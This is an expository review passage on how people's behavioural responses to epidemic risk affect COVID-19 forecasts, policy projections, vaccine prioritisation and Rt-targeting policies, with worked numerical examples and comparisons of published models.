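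Local data from the south of France fit more than one explanation. Berestycki, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Plateaus, rebounds and the effects of individual behaviours in epidemics*, measured the virus in wastewater around the Thau lagoon for nine months. Concentrations reached the same plateau in each place, but on different dates. The paper attributes this to differences between people and natural variation in each person's behaviour. Populations that respond equally to risk would also settle at the same level. The different dates count against a single national lockdown as the cause.

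Tkachenko and colleagues also fitted their model to deaths in the Midwest up to mid-November 2020, and it predicted the height and timing of the winter peak well. The SIR model predicted a peak almost three times too high and about a month too late. But a model in which people respond to deaths would also have predicted an earlier and lower peak than the SIR model, and the comparison did not include one.

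## Forecasts and policy projections with behavioural feedback

A flexible model can easily match past deaths, and few researchers have tested their models further. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review of COVID-19 models with endogenous behaviour, in which 68% of studies fitted their model to data but only 25% compared its forecasts with what happened next. Existing comparisons suggest that feedback matters most for forecasts more than a month ahead. It matters even more for policy projections, which are much harder to check.

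### Mortality forecasts in 2020

Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, screened 386 models and found only seven that covered at least five countries and had public, dated copies of past forecasts. One of the seven came from their employer, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). For forecasts made in October 2020, the median error in total deaths was 1% after one week and 27% after twelve. The two best models had twelve-week errors of about 24%, and the worst had 36%.

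These percentages make the forecasts look better than they were, because total deaths include everyone who had already died. Suppose 10,000 people have died and a forecaster predicts 500 more deaths, but 1,000 occur. The error in total deaths is only 4.5%, although the forecast of new deaths was half the true number. Peaks were hard to date, with a median error of 8 days one week ahead and 29 days eight weeks ahead.

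Some of the seven models that Friedman and colleagues compared, including one from Imperial College London, tended to predict far too many deaths. The Imperial model's baseline assumed that current mobility and restrictions would continue. Friedman and colleagues think the overprediction probably occurred because people and governments react to rising infections, and they suggest that modelling this reaction explicitly may improve forecasts. Their comparison doesn't test this, because the models also differed in many other ways. Modelling the reaction would not have prevented the biggest failures that winter, when many models left out seasonal effects and predicted flat or falling deaths just before a large wave.

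### A simple model against the forecast hub

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, made a more direct test using the CDC's hub, a public collection of weekly predictions of American deaths from dozens of research groups. Their data cover 490,210 forecasts from 61 models, made between April 2020 and March 2021 for horizons of 1 to 20 weeks. The only model they could find in the collection with an endogenous response was IHME's, which switched restrictions on when projected deaths passed 8 per million a day.

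In one comparison of forecasting models, purely statistical models and ensembles, which combine several forecasts, did better over short horizons than most models that simulate transmission. Beyond four or five weeks, the transmission models generally did better. The best type on average, at both short and long horizons, was a transmission model that resets its current number of infections to match the latest data before each forecast.

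They then built a small SEIR model with this resetting step, an effect of the weather and a response to deaths:

β = β0·w / (1 + a·f)^k

Here w is the effect of the weather, f is the perceived risk, and a and k determine how strongly people respond. Perceived risk follows daily deaths per person with a delay, which can be longer when deaths are falling than when they are rising. The model leaves out vaccines, variants, age groups and mobility data. Rahmandad and colleagues fitted it separately to 53 states and territories on each of 46 Sundays, using only the deaths and cases recorded by that date.

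The model with a response to deaths ranked second in accuracy among the hub's models at horizons beyond five weeks. At shorter horizons it was in the top ten, behind several specialised models. It also beat the median of all the forecasts, which few individual models did. Without the response to deaths, it did much worse than the median and worse than most individual entries. Resetting helped only for about the first eight weeks.

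The comparison between versions with and without feedback is the strongest part of this evidence, because nothing else differs between them. But the version without feedback assumes that contacts never change, which few good forecasters assumed by mid-2020. One of the best entries, by the independent data scientist Youyang Gu, had no endogenous response and instead used different reproduction numbers before restrictions, during them and after reopening. So the results show that a long-range forecast needs to account for changing behaviour, but a skilled modeller could also do this without endogenous feedback.

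Rahmandad and colleagues also built their model after the events, and they acknowledge that hindsight may have helped them. The test has 46,116 comparisons, but far fewer are independent, because most states went through the same winter wave. A model that happened to predict that wave would score well in dozens of states.

A simple rule that predicts weekly deaths will stay at their latest value did surprisingly well, beating many of the hub's models. The rule amounts to assuming that Rt is one, and Rahmandad and colleagues attribute its success to feedback, which keeps pulling Rt back towards one. But the rule would do fairly well even if the waves had other causes, because it never predicts the runaway growth that produces the largest errors. The best models beat it at every horizon, though their advantage stopped growing after about twelve weeks.

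### Feedback or mobility data

A modeller who wants to allow for changing behaviour can also feed in mobile phone data. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, compared this approach with two endogenous ones. All three models have the same SEIR structure with ten age groups, and differ only in how contacts change:

- The mobility model multiplies transmission by the square of activity, measured with Google's data on visits to different kinds of places.
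- The compartment model moves susceptible people into a cautious group, with a lower risk of infection, when reported deaths rise. They leave it again as more of the population is susceptible and relaxed, or has recovered.
- The response-function model divides transmission by a number that grows with both recent and total deaths, much like Weitz and colleagues' model of awareness.

The nine places were Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago de Chile and the South African province of Gauteng. For each week of the first wave, Gozzi and colleagues fitted the models to the deaths up to that point and forecast the next four weeks. They scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which penalises wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome. They divided each score by that of a baseline that repeats the last observed value, so a ratio below one means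 the forecast did better than the baseline.

| Model | Median score relative to baseline | Forecasts that beat the baseline | Where it had the best median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment | 0.64 | Nearly 70% | Bogotá, Gauteng, Madrid |
| Mobility | 0.67 | 60% | Chicago, Jakarta, London, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago |
| Response function | 0.83 | 58% | None |

The mobility model came first in more places, but its lead over the compartment model was statistically significant only in Chicago, London and New York. The compartment model's lead was significant in all three places where it came first. The mobility model did worse than the baseline in Bogotá, where people had started staying at home well before local deaths rose, and the response-function model did worse than the baseline in Rio de Janeiro.

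Forecasts based on mobility data need an assumption about future mobility, and Gozzi and colleagues assumed it would stay at its last value. The endogenous models don't need this assumption, since they calculate future caution from projected deaths. But in these models, a new variant or a change in reporting can look like a change in behaviour. The forecasts used later-corrected death counts, which were better than the figures available in 2020 and probably helped all three models. The study compares two ways of including behaviour, but it has no version with fixed contacts, so it doesn't measure how much including behaviour improves forecasts.

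Hong and colleagues compared a model with and without feedback, using hospital data from four US states in the first year of the pandemic. In their model, the share of people who comply with precautions grows when complying has a higher payoff than ignoring the advice, and the payoff depends on prevalence. After 120 days of data, feedback reduced the typical forecast error in Texas, Arizona and California by 34% to 56% over 60 days, and by 31% to 50% over 90 days. It made almost no difference in Colorado, where the assumed change of season was enough to produce the next wave, and at 90 days the model without feedback was slightly better. The comparison gives the model with feedback an advantage, because both models took their disease parameters from earlier research and only the behavioural model had extra parameters to fit to each state.

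### How far ahead feedback matters

A forecaster can hold Rt at its latest value when forecasting a few weeks ahead. Suppose Rt is 1.2, γ is 0.2 per day and growing caution lowers Rt by 0.05 a week. Holding Rt at 1.2 predicts that infections will rise by 75% in two weeks. They actually rise by 52%, so the forecast is about 15% too high. After eight weeks, Rt has fallen to 0.8 and infections are back at their starting level, but the forecast is more than nine times too high.

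Over short horizons, deaths are even less sensitive to changes in behaviour, because most of the people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected. This may be why the hub's statistical models did well for the first month.

An unexpected policy can make even a short-term forecast that includes feedback inaccurate. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, replaced the response function with a large language model, an AI program trained on vast amounts of text. The program determines which contacts each person in a pre-pandemic French contact survey would keep, given the current restrictions and hospital admissions. An epidemic model uses these results to project admissions, which the program then uses for the following week.

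Mao and colleagues used this system to forecast hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead, starting from 13 successive weeks in autumn 2020. Its average weighted interval score was 1,298 (lower is better), compared with 2,443 for a model that froze contacts at their latest estimate from mobility data. One week ahead, it only tied with a standard statistical method. The largest errors were in forecasts from the weeks of 12 and 26 October, just before France's second lockdown. These forecasts kept the existing rules in place, so they projected about 40% to 50% more contacts than the system estimated after the new rules were included.

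Another risk is that the program had learned from its training text what happened in France. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease, and removing further clues made little difference, but they acknowledge that only a new epidemic could rule this out.

### Estimating the response early in an outbreak

Before the first peak, when forecasters most need to know how people will respond to rising deaths, the data are least informative about it. For example, two populations could both have an R0 of 2.5, but with transmission halving at 5 daily deaths per million in the first and at 2.5 in the second. When daily deaths are still at 0.1 per million, transmission is 98.6% of normal in the first population and 97.3% in the second, and infections grow by about 29% a day in both. The two could not be told apart from early death counts, yet daily deaths will later settle at 6.6 per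 million in the first and 3.3 in the second.

Osi and Ghaffarzadegan measured the problem with simulated epidemics with known parameters. They generated 100 sets of daily deaths from the small model that Rahmandad and colleagues had tested on the hub, adding random disturbances. They estimated the parameters from the first 60, 120 or 365 days and forecast deaths for the following year. The table shows how the forecast error changed relative to the behavioural model fitted to 60 days of deaths.

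| Model and data | 60 days | 120 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural model, deaths only | 0 (reference) | −36% | −82% |
| Behavioural model, deaths and contacts | −8% | −79% | −82% |
| Standard SEIR model, deaths only | −11% | +93% | −36% |

At 60 days, the standard model was the most accurate of the three, even though the data came from a model with feedback. It has one parameter to estimate instead of three, and people had hardly begun to respond. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan warn that this early success can make modellers rely on the standard model for too long. At 120 days, its error was three times that of the behavioural model. Estimates of the response became reliable only after a full wave had passed, and this held for delays in perceiving risk from 20 to 200 days.

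Contact data improved forecasts most around the first peak. After a year they added nothing, because the death data were by then enough to estimate how people respond. These results are probably optimistic, since the behavioural model was correct and the contact data had no errors.

The same difficulty arises with real data. In California, Hong and colleagues found that 90 days of data implied too little incentive to comply, and therefore a single large peak. With 120 days, the same model implied strong incentives and a series of shrinking waves. In Santiago, all three models could reproduce the general shape of the wave, but the mobility model of Gozzi and colleagues gave an R0 of 4.2, while the two endogenous models gave 1.9 and 1.8.

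Buckman, Glick and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating and projecting the path of COVID-19 with a model-implied reproduction number*, showed how unstable the resulting projections can be. They calculated the transmission rate that would reproduce recorded infections in China, Italy, the United States and Brazil, then fitted a model of how that rate responded to earlier numbers of infected people. Using data up to 19 July 2020, they projected that American infections would peak around 8 August and that the epidemic would end with about 8.9 million cases. The United States passed that number in the autumn, as a much larger wave was beginning. Buckman and colleagues had cautioned that their projections could shift greatly from one week to the next and were not definitive forecasts.

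### Forecasts that change the outcome

People may respond to a published forecast as well as to current deaths. In Record and Pershing's simulations, quick responses lowered the peak by about 8% when people reacted to the current number of infections and by about 12% when they reacted to the predicted peak. Forecasts that were too high lowered the peak further and gave people more time to react, while forecasts that were too low made the peak worse. If people reacted slowly, the size of the error hardly mattered.

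Forecasters can sometimes account for the effect of the forecast itself. Suppose that a hospital would admit 100 patients a day at the peak if nobody published a forecast, and that every two predicted admissions frighten people enough to prevent one. A forecast of 100 would lead to only 50 admissions, whereas a forecast of 67 would lead to about 67. To find the accurate forecast, the forecaster has to know how strongly people react to forecasts, which is even harder to measure than their reaction to deaths.

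This makes accuracy an incomplete measure of a forecast's value. In the example, publishing 100 is inaccurate but prevents 17 more admissions a day than publishing 67. Record and Pershing raise the ethical question of whether a forecaster should ever prefer the more alarming number. Their simulations leave out an important risk, that people who see several forecasts fail will ignore the next one. The problem is small for forecasts of deaths in the next two weeks, because it is too late to prevent most of them.

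### Why a fitted path misleads about a new policy

A model that forecasts well can still be wrong about the effects of a policy. Purely statistical models can't project these effects at all, as *SL-BiLEM* (2026) points out, because they only extend patterns in past data. A transmission model can, but its projections depend on how contacts change under the new policy.

Suppose that deaths are steady at 6.6 per million a day, as in the earlier example, and a government is considering a mask order that cuts transmission by 20%. A modeller who has fitted a path for β to past deaths multiplies it by 0.8. Rt falls from 1 to 0.8, and the model projects that deaths will fall by more than 90% in two months. If people respond to deaths, however, they relax as deaths fall, and deaths drop only to 5 per million a day. If the government later lifts the order, the fitted path implies an Rt of 1.25 and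 twenty times as many deaths after two months, whereas with feedback deaths return to 6.6. The fixed path therefore exaggerates both the benefit of introducing a measure and the danger of ending it.

Using a transmission path fitted under one policy to predict the effects of another is open to the Lucas critique. Bisin and Moro illustrate this with a naive policymaker who sets the infection levels for locking down and reopening without allowing for how people will change their behaviour. They argue that such mistakes can do serious harm, although they describe their model as too stylised for precise predictions.

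Adding a response function solves only part of the problem, because the response may depend on policy. In the example, the fitted responsiveness combines private caution with government orders. Suppose that each accounts for half of it, and a new government promises never to issue another order. If private caution doesn't change, responsiveness halves and the steady level of deaths doubles to 13.2 per million a day. A modeller who kept the old responsiveness would still predict 6.6. People might also become more careful once they know that no lockdown will protect them, in which case the level of deaths would lie between the two. Models of individual choice can be used to predict such changes from people's preferences, but the modeller has to assume what those preferences are. These models also predict that people will have more contact when masks and tests make it safer.

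A language model can also project the response to an untried policy, because it can take a description of the policy as input. When Mao and colleagues gave their model the rules that France adopted, the typical error in projected admissions was 3% after one week and 22% after four. They then projected that keeping the late-October rules instead of locking down would have led to 46% more admissions over four weeks. The model's accuracy under the adopted rules makes this projection more believable, but no data can confirm it, and why the model drops a contact is harder to inspect than a formula.

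### Which group to vaccinate first

Behavioural feedback can change which policy is best, including who should be vaccinated first. In most models of COVID-19, giving the first doses to older people saved the most lives because their risk of dying was much higher. Hazhir Rahmandad found in 2022 that vaccinating people with many contacts first can save more lives once the model includes a response to the risk of death. *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of vaccine-priority models, describes several in which contacts depend on recent infections, hospital admissions or deaths. In one, contacts fall exponentially as deaths from a few days earlier rise, which fits the data better than leaving the response out.

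A simplified example shows how the reversal happens. Suppose R0 is 2.5, 0.5% of infected people die, and there are enough doses for only one group. Vaccinating older people cuts only the average fatality rate, by 60%, while vaccinating younger people cuts only transmission, by 30%. Transmission halves for every 5 daily deaths per million, and deaths stay close to their steady level.

| Deaths per million | No vaccine | Older people first | Younger people first |
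|---|---|---|---|
| Whole epidemic, contacts never change | 4,500 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Steady daily level, people respond to deaths | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| First six months, people respond to deaths | 1,050 | 830 | 640 |
| First year, people respond to deaths | 1,800 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Until herd immunity, people respond to deaths | 3,000 | 1,200 | 2,100 |

If contacts never change, vaccinating older people is clearly better than vaccinating younger people. If people respond to deaths, the steady level of deaths depends on R0 and on how strongly people respond, but not on the fatality rate. After older people are vaccinated, deaths drop, everyone else becomes less careful, and infections rise until daily deaths return to about their previous level. Vaccinating younger people lowers the reproduction number, so deaths settle at a lower level and people can have more contacts.

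The advantage of vaccinating younger people first lasts only about a year in this example. Vaccinating older people first leads to more infections, which build immunity faster and are less deadly on average, so total deaths are eventually much lower. Vaccinating younger people first therefore saves more lives only if doses for everyone else arrive soon enough, as they did in rich countries in 2021. The example also overstates the benefit of this option, because it ignores that protecting younger people would leave a larger share of infections among older people and raise the average fatality rate.

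The reversal depends even more on what people react to. If they react to infections instead of deaths, vaccinating older people doesn't make anyone relax, and it cuts deaths by 60%, compared with about 39% for vaccinating younger people. Caution may also differ between groups. *Effect of homophily and correlation of beliefs on COVID-19* finds that the best group to vaccinate first depends on how much more high-risk people reduce their contacts than others do. A government can't decide whom to vaccinate first from biological data alone, and it would help to survey who is still being careful, and why, before the first doses arrive.

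### Fixed plans and policies steered by Rt

If the response to a policy is so uncertain, a government may do better to adjust its policy as results come in. Suppose officials believe R0 is 2.5 and plan to hold Rt at 0.95 until a vaccine arrives by cutting contacts 62%. If R0 is really 3, Rt is 1.14 under the plan, and infections grow sixteenfold in 100 days. If R0 is really 2, a 52.5% cut would have been enough, and people give up more contacts than they need to.

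Officials who watch Rt instead would notice the problem without knowing R0. If they took three weeks to tighten the rules, infections would rise by 80% before Rt returned to 0.95. Private caution would also limit the damage under the fixed plan, but only after more people had died.

Economic simulations of an 18-month wait for a vaccine give the same ranking. In these simulations, a planner chooses how far to reduce employment, weighing lost output against deaths, and people also choose to work less as deaths rise. Employment falls by the larger of the two reductions. When the planner knows the disease and people's response exactly, the best plan is a schedule that changes over time, and three successive levels of restriction work almost as well as continuous adjustment. The schedule performs badly when the planner misjudges R0 or how strongly employment affects transmission. If the virus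 spreads more easily than expected, many more people die, and if it spreads less easily, the restrictions cause needless economic losses.

A policy that tracks a target for Rt comes close to the best result in either case, because the best target hardly depends on what the planner gets wrong. For values of R0 between about 2.6 and 3.2, the best cut in employment during the strictest phase varied by about 400%, but the corresponding reproduction number varied by only about 6% and stayed just below one.

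The simulated planner observes Rt without the delays of real surveillance. A government that reacts strongly to late estimates can cause the same waves as a population that does, which is one reason to leave some weeks between policy changes, as the simulated policy does. Because Rt does not measure the level of infection, officials also need a target for infections or deaths, like the response to the level of cases in the three-parameter rule for US states.
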